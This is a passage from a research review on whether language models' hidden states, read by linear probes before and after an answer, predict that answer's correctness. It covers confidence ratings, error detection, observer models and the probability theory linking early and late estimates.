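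The models tested were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with the larger Qwen-3-32B added later. On complete test sets, a model's own states predicted its success almost no better than other models' states did. Gemma's states had a slight advantage in predicting its own success on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside predictors of the other models' success. Gemma's advantage therefore probably comes from representing questions well, not from special access to its own chances of success.

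Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a private signal. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. A perfect predictor of Llama's success would therefore be right about Qwen's on about 80 percent of the factual questions, without any information about Qwen. To remove this advantage, they tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other wrong. They still trained the probes on all the questions, because in a training set of only disagreements the two models' labels would be exact opposites, and a probe could predict the outside model's result and reverse it.

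The table shows how much AUROC rises when the probe reads the model's own state instead of the best outside state. Each range covers the four models at the best layer.

| Dataset | All questions | Only questions where the models' results differ |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.007 to +0.031 | +0.012 to +0.081 |
| HotpotQA | −0.012 to +0.024 | +0.031 to +0.045 |
| Mintaka | −0.011 to +0.011 | +0.005 to +0.065 |
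| MATH | −0.016 to +0.004 | −0.007 to +0.011 |
| GSM1K (school word problems) | −0.029 to −0.009 | −0.145 to +0.015 |

On factual questions the advantage is small but consistent, and it was statistically significant in all nine combinations of the three smaller models with the three factual datasets. There was no advantage in mathematics, and on GSM1K outside states usually predicted better. The disagreement sets for GSM1K contain only about 140 to 220 questions, so the exact size of that deficit is unreliable. In mathematics the models also wrote out their working before giving an answer, and the reason one model succeeds where another fails may arise only during that working.

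Even the largest advantage on factual questions leaves a weak predictor. The reported figures imply that, on TriviaQA questions where the models disagreed, the AUROC for Gemma rose only from about 0.48 to 0.56. The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If Llama's state contains a signal specific to Llama that it will succeed, a probe trained on that state to predict Qwen's results will learn to rely on the signal, because the two models usually succeed or fail together. When they don't, the signal always predicts the wrong result for Qwen. The gap is still evidence that hidden states contain model-specific information, but this disadvantage accounts for part of its size.

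The depth at which the advantage appears fits an explanation based on memory. The advantage is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and grows from there. No such pattern appears at any depth in mathematics.

Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, gave that to the model, and trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. The probe kept 54 to 75 percent of its above-chance performance on the factual datasets. It kept 76 percent on MATH, where a word such as "eigenvalue" indicates the kind of problem, but none on GSM1K, where the nouns are everyday things like savings accounts. Much of the factual signal therefore comes from familiar names, which is consistent with the known-entity features that Ferrando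 and colleagues found.

Recognizing a name may not help with one common kind of error, in which the model recalls a real association but gives a wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model recalled something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. For instance, a model that names New Haven as the capital of Connecticut has recalled a city associated with the state. On these errors, detectors that use LLaMA's internal states had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69.

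### Comparing two answers to one question

A right answer and a wrong answer to the same question share its topic, format and difficulty, so a probe that scores the right one higher must be using some other information. The probe can't make this comparison at the last prompt token, because causal attention makes the state there identical for both answers. It has to read the state slightly later, after the model has begun to reason but before it states a conclusion.

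Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. "Looped" means that it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The main task was a set of synthetic logic puzzles in which the model had to label a statement true, false or unknown based on some facts and rules. Kirin sampled four answers to each puzzle and averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test included only answers with no stated conclusion in those 48 tokens.

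On the first 599 puzzles, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right. Predictions from the probabilities of the tokens the model had written so far reached only 0.515. But the model fails more often on puzzles that need longer proofs, and predictions from the number of proof steps and prompt length reached 0.686 without using any hidden states.

Kirin therefore ran a second test on 1,164 harder puzzles, with the analysis fixed in advance. The new baseline combined the token probabilities with six facts about each puzzle, including its correct option, which would be unknown for a new puzzle. This baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states alone scored 0.683, and the two together scored 0.734. The 95 percent interval for the increase of 0.053 runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may have added a little or nothing. Adding the pre-answer state,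 taken at the last prompt token, to the facts about the puzzle raised the score by only 0.026, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.058.

The result was clearer in comparisons between a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of 73 such pairs (interval 64 to 83 percent), while the baseline did so in 52 percent. Puzzle difficulty cannot explain this, since it is the same for both answers.

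A later check suggests that the probe was detecting reasoning that would settle on an answer too soon. In 78 percent of the 237 pairs in the whole set, the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76 percent of those pairs correctly but only 52 percent of the others. The signal was also visible in the text, because a word-frequency classifier that read the same 48 tokens ranked 75 percent of the 73 pairs correctly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that for finished answers, too, ten simple features of the text do at least as well as hidden-state probes.

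The result within puzzles has not been reproduced elsewhere. The probe correctly ranked 53 percent of 253 pairs on GSM8K and 57 percent of 102 pairs on a closely related Ouro model. Both intervals include 50 percent but are too wide to rule out a modest effect.

### Separating correctness from the training cutoff

Dates create another shortcut, because a model's training data ends at a cutoff. If a dataset combines easy questions about events before the cutoff with questions about events after it, nearly all the model's correct answers will be about the earlier events. A probe for correctness can then succeed by detecting a year such as 2025 in the question.

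Vladimir Kazei built the ConfabQA dataset for *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* so that a question's early date would not imply a right answer. Its 784 questions include 153 about obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). Qwen3-1.7B got only a third of these right.

Kazei also trained four classifiers that had no access to the hidden state. One used word frequencies, and another used features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area, and the fourth added both the subject area and a label for whether the question was well known, obscure or about events after the cutoff. The table compares the percent accuracy of the strongest of the four with that of the probe on Qwen3-1.7B's pre-answer state.

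| What the classifier predicts | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Strongest question classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Right or not, before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| Right or not, obscure questions only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, all such replies | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 |

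On questions from before the cutoff, the probe beats guessing by 32 points but beats the question classifier by only 3. Even this 3-point margin overstates the probe's advantage, because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four question classifiers. For this small model, almost all of the correctness signal is available from the question.

The probe is more convincing when it predicts whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer. Its margin over the best question classifier was 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Much of the signal in Qwen concerns the first word of the reply. When Kazei converted the probe's direction into scores for possible next tokens, the ten highest were all forms of "as", and most of Qwen's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Steering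 along this direction made nearly all of 30 wrong replies open with refusal wording, but only 30 percent of them became actual refusals. The signal was therefore specific to the model, but it reflected a coming choice of words rather than knowledge of whether the model could answer.

Llama 3.2 3B's correctness probe beat the best question classifier by much more than Qwen's did. On two larger trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, its margins were 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Leaving out refusals reduced Llama's margins only to 20.8 and 17.7. Size does not explain the difference, because a Qwen model larger than Llama had a margin of 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests, but did not test, that Llama's later training is responsible because it taught the model to refuse questions it tended to get wrong.

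Llama's large margin doesn't show that the signal is private, because the question classifiers were simple and a capable language model can extract much more from a question than word frequencies can. Ashuach and colleagues found that, on the complete TriviaQA test set, another model's state predicted Llama-3.1-8B's success as well as its own state did. That result may not carry over to the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which differs in size and version, but the same comparison might remove most of the smaller model's margin.

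### Useful predictions without self-knowledge

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model with privileged access to its own state should assess that state better than another model with the same outside information. Probes meet a similar standard by a small margin on factual questions but have not yet met it on mathematics. On the logic puzzles, a reader of the visible text does as well as the probe. The refusal signal in Qwen and Gemma beats simple text classifiers, but Kazei did not compare it with another model's state.

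A probe that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within a subject can still be useful. In the geography and sport example, a user who accepts only the geography answers raises accuracy from 50 to 80 percent, though the probe reflects only the model's average accuracy in each subject. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) shows how well a signal shared across models can predict correctness. Its predictor, trained on the results of many language models, predicted other models' correctness at least as well as its own, and it beat models trained to predict only their own correctness. Lugoloobi and colleagues cut costs by sending easy problems to cheaper models, which also requires no self-knowledge. *HARISSA* (2026), which uses probes to choose a model size for each query, describes the pre-answer state as reflecting both the question's difficulty and what the particular model knows.

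If two equally good models find the same questions hard, a signal of that shared difficulty gives no reason to prefer either model on a particular question. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 frontier models whether they could solve each question, then checked whether the more confident model of each pair was also more likely to succeed. The relationship was very weak, and it disappeared once they allowed for differences in the models' overall accuracy. Mathematics was an apparent exception, but only because models trained to reason worked out the problem before saying whether they could solve it. Stated confidence can miss information that a probe would find, so these results don't rule out a private signal in the models' hidden states.

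## What the state after the answer adds

Once the answer is in its context, the model can check whether that answer fits the question, for example whether New Haven is the capital of Connecticut. With multiple-choice questions, it can start this check earlier because the prompt already contains the options.

Evidence that models check their own answers comes mainly from studies of how they rate their confidence and catch their mistakes. But a probe on the post-answer state may pick up features of the answer's text that any reader could find.

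### Where a model's stated confidence comes from

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, as a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two accounts of how the model produces this rating. On the just-in-time account, the model computes its confidence only when asked, by going back to the question and the answer. On the cached-retrieval account, the model evaluates its answer as soon as it finishes answering, stores the result in its hidden states and retrieves it when asked.

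The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, and questions from TriviaQA. The model first answered each question. A second prompt then showed it the question and its answer, followed by a line break, instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, and the word "Confidence" with a colon. Because the line break comes before the instructions, causal attention keeps the model's state there from depending on the request for a rating. The model produces the rating at the final colon. If it stores confidence early, changing the state at the line break should alter the rating, and do so in earlier layers than changing the state at the colon.

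Kumaran and colleagues steered the model with a direction they computed by averaging its states for 25 answers it had rated "almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 it had rated "no chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The effect at the final colon peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

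A patching experiment gave a similar result. The researchers erased the answer by replacing its token vectors with averages from other questions, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring only the line-break state at layer 25 from the undisturbed run recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring only the state at the next token recovered none.

The line-break state might have affected the rating only because it held the answer, not an assessment of it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved line-break states from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings. This is the best evidence that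 the state holds something like confidence, since any answer it carried over was unrelated to the new question.

Finally, they traced the route by blocking attention between particular tokens. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and the answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the token after the line break. With a shortened prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21 percent. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20 percent, and did so in earlier layers, as the cached-retrieval account predicts.

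With the original prompt, blocking the direct path from the colon to the line break made no difference. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the stored confidence reached the colon through the instructions in between, which were more than 100 tokens long. If so, information about the question and answer could have taken the same route, and some of the computation could have happened after the request. The experiments show that stored confidence contributes to the rating, but the effects were 20 to 25 percent, so other factors may contribute too. The researchers call retrieval the dominant mechanism, though not the only one.

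The experiments also don't establish whether the model evaluated the answer when it first wrote it. The prompt for the original answer began with the confidence instructions, while the second prompt ended with them, so the text before the line break and the model's state at the line break were both different. The experiments show only that the model evaluates an answer while rereading it, before it reaches the request for a rating.

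The main findings also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics problems, and with ratings from 0 to 100. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in text before it answers, patching and swapping the line-break state still affected the ratings, but erasing it did not. Probes detected the same information throughout the written reasoning, increasing towards the end, so the model could probably retrieve it from elsewhere.

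### What the rating contains beyond token probabilities

A model's stated confidence could be no more than a summary of its token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by predicting the ratings from six summaries of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. They then added the line-break state and measured the improvement:

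R²_unique = R²_both − R²_probabilities

The six summaries together explained 10 percent of the variation in the ratings (R²), and the line-break state explained a further 38 percent. In a separate comparison that used a different penalty on large probe weights, the line-break state explained about 75 percent of the variation, and the state just before the answer explained about 20 percent. Most of what determines the rating can therefore be read from the model's state only after it answers.

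The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness slightly better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. The additional information in the confidence rating must therefore include some that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

That information still affects what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. A model's verbal confidence in the first round helped predict which questions it would decline to answer in the second, even when the researchers controlled for its token probabilities. Verbal confidence did this despite being worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

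In this second study, steering at the last token before the answer changed Gemma's abstention rate from 66.5 percent at the low-confidence extreme to 7 percent at the high-confidence extreme. With open questions, steering at the corresponding position had not changed the later rating. The results probably differ because the multiple-choice prompt already contained the possible answers and the model chose whether to abstain at the same position where the researchers intervened.

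### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists who study decisions distinguish two ways confidence could arise. In a first-order system, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. In a second-order system, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation made after the choice.

Suppose a model gives New Haven a probability of 0.5 and Hartford 0.3, and greedy decoding selects New Haven because it has the highest probability. A first-order system uses that 0.5 as its confidence, so it can't rate another city above the one it chose. A second-order system can assess the question together with the completed answer and conclude that Hartford fits better. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this to human memory, where someone who can't recall a name may still recognize that a suggested name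 is wrong.

They argue that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors. This is too strong, since a system whose best answer has a probability of 0.2 could correctly report that the answer is probably wrong. But it can't prefer an alternative to the answer it chose, or tell a right answer from a wrong one with the same probability. A useful test is therefore whether a model's judgments of its answers vary in ways that token probabilities do not predict.

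Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions with greedy decoding. A second prompt showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct, and a third asked it to answer the question again. The model judged 98 percent of its right answers correct, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.70, while token probabilities were close to chance at 0.53, which supports the second-order account.

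Kumaran and colleagues then trained probes on the state at the line break after the answer, which again came before the request for a verdict. The table compares the AUROCs of these probes with those of the best combination of observable signals. These signals include token probabilities, stated confidence and, in the last two rows, the strength of the model's "yes" or "no".

| What the predictor has to predict | Number of answers | Observable signals | Probe |
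|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model endorses its answer | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer is now right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The 0.986 in the first row measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer is correct. The model misses 68 percent of its errors, so a perfect predictor of its verdicts would miss them too. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but at only 0.46 with actual correctness. The verdict is thus largely settled before the model is asked for one.

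The last row is the most interesting for self-correction, since no observable signal predicted which revisions would succeed. But an AUROC of 0.614 means the outcome was only weakly predictable. Accuracy also rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent in the second round of answers, and Kumaran and colleagues attribute this rise to the evaluation stored after the answer. Some of the improvement may instead come from the extra writing, because the second answers were often long and included reasoning, while the first had to be short.

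To test for a causal role, they measured how well the model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so d′ is 0 when the model endorses right and wrong answers equally often. On 1,000 test questions, d′ was 1.17, and it fell to 0.09 when the researchers erased the answer. Restoring only the line-break state at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, which recovered 74 percent of the drop, or (0.89 − 0.09)/(1.17 − 0.09).

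Erasing the line-break state alone had almost no effect on d′. Erasing both that state and the last answer token lowered d′ more than erasing the last answer token alone (0.31 versus 0.82 at layer 27), so the two states evidently carry much of the same information. The line-break state is therefore sufficient for most of the model's error detection but not necessary. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

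### What the text of the answer gives away

Wrong answers often look different from right ones. They may be shorter, incomplete or badly formatted, and a probe on the post-answer state can use these clues. Kumaran and colleagues checked for them with a classifier that received only word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer. Its AUROC was only 0.564 for predicting the model's verdict, so these simple features can't explain the probe's 0.986. For predicting whether the second answer would be right, the classifier reached 0.585, so the same features could explain some of the probe's 0.614 on revised errors. Word frequencies are also a poor guide to whether an answer fits its question, and a stronger text classifier could score much higher.

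For longer answers, simple features of the text can be enough to judge correctness. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports a test in which small models wrote conclusions to sets of logical premises. The test compared a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, including its length, format and completeness, with probes on the hidden states of the model that wrote it. When keyword matching decided which answers counted as correct, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new material and the probe 0.856. With stricter labels from two language-model judges, the classifier reached 0.947 for a 4-billion-parameter model and the probe 0.818. Combining the visible features with the probe did not help. The models' failures tended to be fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot.

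The choice of labels also affected the results. Keyword matching counted 15.7 percent of the answers as correct, while the judges counted only 5.5 percent. A keyword label partly describes the answer's wording, so a probe can predict it by detecting the wording, even if the hidden state contains no information about correctness. Testing on new material does not expose the problem, since the new labels have the same flaw.

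A second experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* removed differences in writing quality by supplying the conclusions. The model had to say whether each conclusion followed from the premises, and half contained a single change that made them wrong. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" all 1,200 times, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Much of this information was also in the output. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

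In the same experiment, the researchers measured how much of the signal depended on the fit between premises and conclusion. Without the premises, a probe could still separate true from false conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them, so many false conclusions were evidently implausible in themselves. But for conclusions made false by swapping who did what to whom without changing the words, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. This comparison isolates the evaluation of fit better than most, because the wording reveals little about whether a conclusion is true.

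### How much hidden states add to everything in the output

Visible features are only part of what an outside observer can use. Anyone with access to token probabilities can include them, and can also ask the model the same question several times to see whether its answers agree. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, put all of this into one baseline and asked how much a probe improves it. They define the gain as

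Δ = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

The baseline combined five kinds of information: the answer's identity, its format, its full text, the token probabilities and agreement between samples, and the prompt. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks, one open-ended and one multiple choice. In the open-ended task, the models had to recall the catalog identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The researchers read the hidden states at the identifier's tokens or at the answer letter, so the states could reflect the answer in both tasks.

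| Task and model | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Qwen's gain on identifiers also rose to 0.004 with a better way of reading the hidden states. All the gains in the table were statistically distinguishable from zero. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.026 to 0.052. The gain for these answers had been 0.060 with an earlier baseline that left out the explanations Llama wrote with its choice. More than a third of that apparent contribution from hidden states was available in the omitted text.

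The gains on the two tasks are similar when measured as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score of 1. By that measure, all the gains in the table are between 14 and 17 percent. The baseline on identifiers was already close to 1, which left little room for improvement. The identifier task is also unusually easy for a baseline because the same invented identifiers can appear in the training and test questions. A classifier given only the identifier reached 0.983 for Qwen, probably in large part by learning which identifiers were fake.

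These results count against using a probe's AUROC alone as evidence of hidden knowledge. On identifiers, the probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.915 but added almost nothing. A probe can still take less compute than the baseline, since it needs only one pass rather than several sampled answers to the same question.

### Reading the answer with a different model

If a post-answer probe mainly evaluates text, it should also work on the hidden states of a model that did not write the answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of responses that six language models wrote from supplied passages. Human annotators had marked every statement that the passages did not support. The task is therefore to detect whether the passages support a response, and a supported response can still be false if the passages are false.

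Rathmayr and colleagues had a separate model, the observer, read the passages, the question and the finished response without writing anything. They averaged its hidden states over the response, at a layer near the middle of the network, and used 15,090 annotated responses to train a linear probe to detect whether a response contained anything unsupported. On 2,700 test responses, probes on four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers directly gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, although a better prompt might narrow the gap.

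In a smaller comparison, the observer's state just before the response was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.52, while its average over the response reached 0.73 to 0.80. This is expected because every set of passages came with responses from all six models, and the observer's state before the response is the same whichever model wrote it.

Some of the high score comes from pooling the six models' responses. Unsupported statements appeared in 9 percent of GPT-4's responses but in 56 percent of Mistral-7B's, so a probe gains by detecting which model probably wrote a response. For the largest observer, the AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.857 when it is computed for each model separately and then averaged. Response length explains less of the score. Longer responses more often contained unsupported statements, and length alone scored 0.664, but the probe still scored 0.881 among responses of similar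 length. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data changed the results by about 0.02 at most.

### Why the signal need not come from the answering process

For any one model, the post-answer state depends only on the text, which makes the success of observers less surprising. If the rest of the text is the same, the state after "Hartford" is the same whether the model sampled the name by luck or a researcher pasted it in. A high correctness signal at that point shows that the model represents the answer as fitting the question, but it does not show that the model would have produced the answer or, if it did produce it, how.

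In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 trivia questions and presented them to Gemma as another candidate's answers to judge. Gemma accepted 31 percent of the plausible wrong answers, 11 percent of the clearly wrong ones and 2 percent of those from unrelated subjects. Although Gemma had not written the clearly wrong answers, a probe trained on its own answers predicted its verdicts on them with an AUROC of 0.84.

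Gemma accepted 59 percent of its own wrong answers to the same questions. This may not reflect a bias toward its own work, because Gemma's errors occur on questions it can't answer, while GPT-4o's wrong answers also covered the many questions Gemma can answer. A fair test would compare the two models' wrong answers on only the questions that Gemma gets wrong.

The answering process could still add information. When a model reads its own answer after the original prompt, later tokens can attend to the earlier states that produced the answer. If the model nearly answered "Hartford" instead of "New Haven", the state after "New Haven" could reflect that. An observer has no access to those earlier states, so it must judge the answer using its own knowledge and the supplied text.

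One way to measure this contribution would be to train probes on the writer's states and on an equally capable observer's, for the same answers, and compare the results. Ashuach and colleagues made this comparison for states at the end of the question and found a small advantage for the model's own states on factual questions. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test the writers' own states, and outside researchers cannot read the states of two of their six writers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, because those models are closed.

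## How the two readings should relate, and what paired measurements show

Estimates of correctness made before and after an answer can differ widely even when both are accurate. Probability theory determines how they should relate on average, which gives a standard for judging the gaps researchers find.

### The early estimate as an average

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define both estimates for models that write out their reasoning. Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning and a the answer, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

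before = P(c = 1 | x)

after = P(c = 1 | x, z, a)

Before the model answers, the relevant quantity is the chance that it will answer the prompt correctly, whichever answer it gives. Afterward, it is the chance that the answer it gave is right. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), based on the question alone, and P(True), based on a proposed answer, form the same kind of pair.

The law of total probability links the two. With the reasoning left out for simplicity, it gives

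P(c = 1 | x) = Σ_a P(a | x) · P(c = 1 | x, a)

A calibrated early estimate therefore equals the average of the calibrated later estimates across all the answers the model might give, weighted by each answer's probability.

Suppose an early probe cannot distinguish between the questions in a large group, and the model's answers to them fall into two kinds, A and B.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Share of these that are right | Product |
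|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The best early estimate is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60 for every question in the group. Once the answer is visible, the best estimate is 0.90 for A and 0.15 for B.

Waiting reduces the squared error, (estimate − c)², averaged over many answers. An early estimate of 0.60 is off by 0.4 when the answer is right and by 0.6 when it is wrong, so its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. No early estimate can do better here, however good the probe. The later estimates have an expected squared error of 0.09 on A and 0.1275 on B, or 0.105 overall.

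The estimate rises by 0.30 for A and falls by 0.45 for B, and these changes cancel out on average. The improvement of 0.135 is exactly the average squared gap between the two estimates, 0.6 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0.45², so a later reading that always matched the early one would add nothing. Two good estimates should therefore differ on a single answer, and that difference is not evidence of confabulation.

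Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. When asked whose secretary Della Street was, the model gave itself a 0.20 chance of success, recalled that she worked for the fictional lawyer Perry Mason, and raised its confidence to 0.90. When asked when the Colombian municipality of San Eduardo was founded, it started at 0.80, wrote that it had no date stored, incorrectly guessed 1730, and dropped to 0.30. The drop is consistent with a confabulated date, but confidence changed more in the first example, where the model recalled the correct answer.

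The averaging relation holds exactly only if the later estimate uses everything the earlier one used. Two separately trained probes may not satisfy it for each question, even if both are calibrated, because the later probe may not use something the earlier one uses. Calibrated probes always satisfy a weaker version over a whole dataset. Each probe's average score equals the model's accuracy, so the average gap between their scores is zero.

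### Why an early reading cannot pick out the failed run

All runs of one prompt share the same pre-answer state, so an early probe can predict how many will fail but not which ones. If the success rate on a prompt is p, even a perfect early estimate has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is largest when success and failure are equally likely.

Chance in the model's sampling also caps the AUROC. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of questions, a probe that predicted every rate exactly would reach an AUROC of only 5/6, or about 0.83. A moderate early score can therefore reflect this chance rather than a weak probe.

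In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for prompts on which a model's runs split in this way. Akarlar sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts and searched each one for words that marked it as right or wrong. On 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong. For example, when completing a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, the model was right in three runs (Naypyidaw) and wrong in 17, with answers such as Yangon, the former capital.

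Runs split most often on prompts with a false premise, such as the Amazon flowing through Europe (13 of 14 prompts). Results were more uniform for the 22 prompts about invented people, places and theories, with the model answering each one wrongly in at least 13 of the 20 runs. These prompts are the most likely to produce confabulation, and random sampling does little to limit how accurate an early warning can be for them.

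The shared state predicted each prompt's rate of wrong completions, with a correlation of 0.776 on prompts left out of training. But most of this correlation came from differences between the kinds of prompt. Among the prompts about invented things the correlation was −0.05, among those with false premises it was −0.20, and among the factual ones it was 0.45, which was not statistically significant for 14 prompts. A reading from the network's first layer, which has done little processing, reached 0.621 over the whole set.

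Akarlar also argues that the first sampled token commits the model to a right or wrong path, and that wrong paths are harder to leave. As evidence, Akarlar patched the state at that token from one run into another run of the same prompt. At the most effective of 28 layers, a state from a wrong run made a right run wrong in 87.5 percent of 24 trials. The reverse patch corrected a wrong run in at best 33.3 percent of trials, while sampling the prompt afresh gave a right completion 10.4 percent of the time.

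The difference between the two directions is less certain than it appears from these figures. Akarlar does not report how often a right run goes wrong without a patch, so the 87.5 percent has no baseline. Picking the best of 28 layers also favors results that are high by chance. In a later test, the same patch at the same layer turned 58.3 percent of right runs wrong. The experiment shows that a sampled token can separate runs that start from identical states, but that token becomes part of the input, so the later states will inevitably differ somewhat.

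### When the prompt already determines the answer

Under greedy decoding, one answer has probability 1, so the sum in the averaging relation has a single term and the ideal early and late estimates are equal. In principle, the finished answer adds no information, because anyone with the prompt, the weights and enough computing power could have produced it.

A probe on the pre-answer state cannot carry out that computation, because it only takes a weighted sum of the numbers at one position. The model performs many more steps as it writes, and their results may make correctness much easier for a probe to detect. For instance, the product of 47 and 23 follows from the question, but checking whether 1,081 is right is a different task from predicting whether a model will get it right. The last prompt token may also lack some details of the question, which later tokens can recover through attention.

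When the reading taken after the answer is better than the one taken before it, the improvement under greedy decoding reflects the extra computation. If the model samples its answer, the improvement also reflects which answer was sampled, and no early reading could contain that information. Measuring the improvement on the same questions under both kinds of decoding would separate the two effects.

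### How much probes gain from the answer

Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes did only slightly worse before the answer than after it, and studies that predict correctness also often find small gains from including the answer. Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *FACTCHECKMATE*. They trained small neural networks to predict whether 15 language models would answer correctly. One version received the hidden states for the question alone, and another also received those for the answer. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would score 50 percent. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the answer added.

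| Questions | Average gain | Range over the 15 models | Models for which the question alone did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual) | 3.2 | 0.8 to 8.8 | 0 |
| MedMCQA (medical) | 2.6 | −2.3 to 8.0 | 2 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 0.5 | −4.7 to 8.0 | 7 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | −0.1 | −4.0 to 3.9 | 10 |

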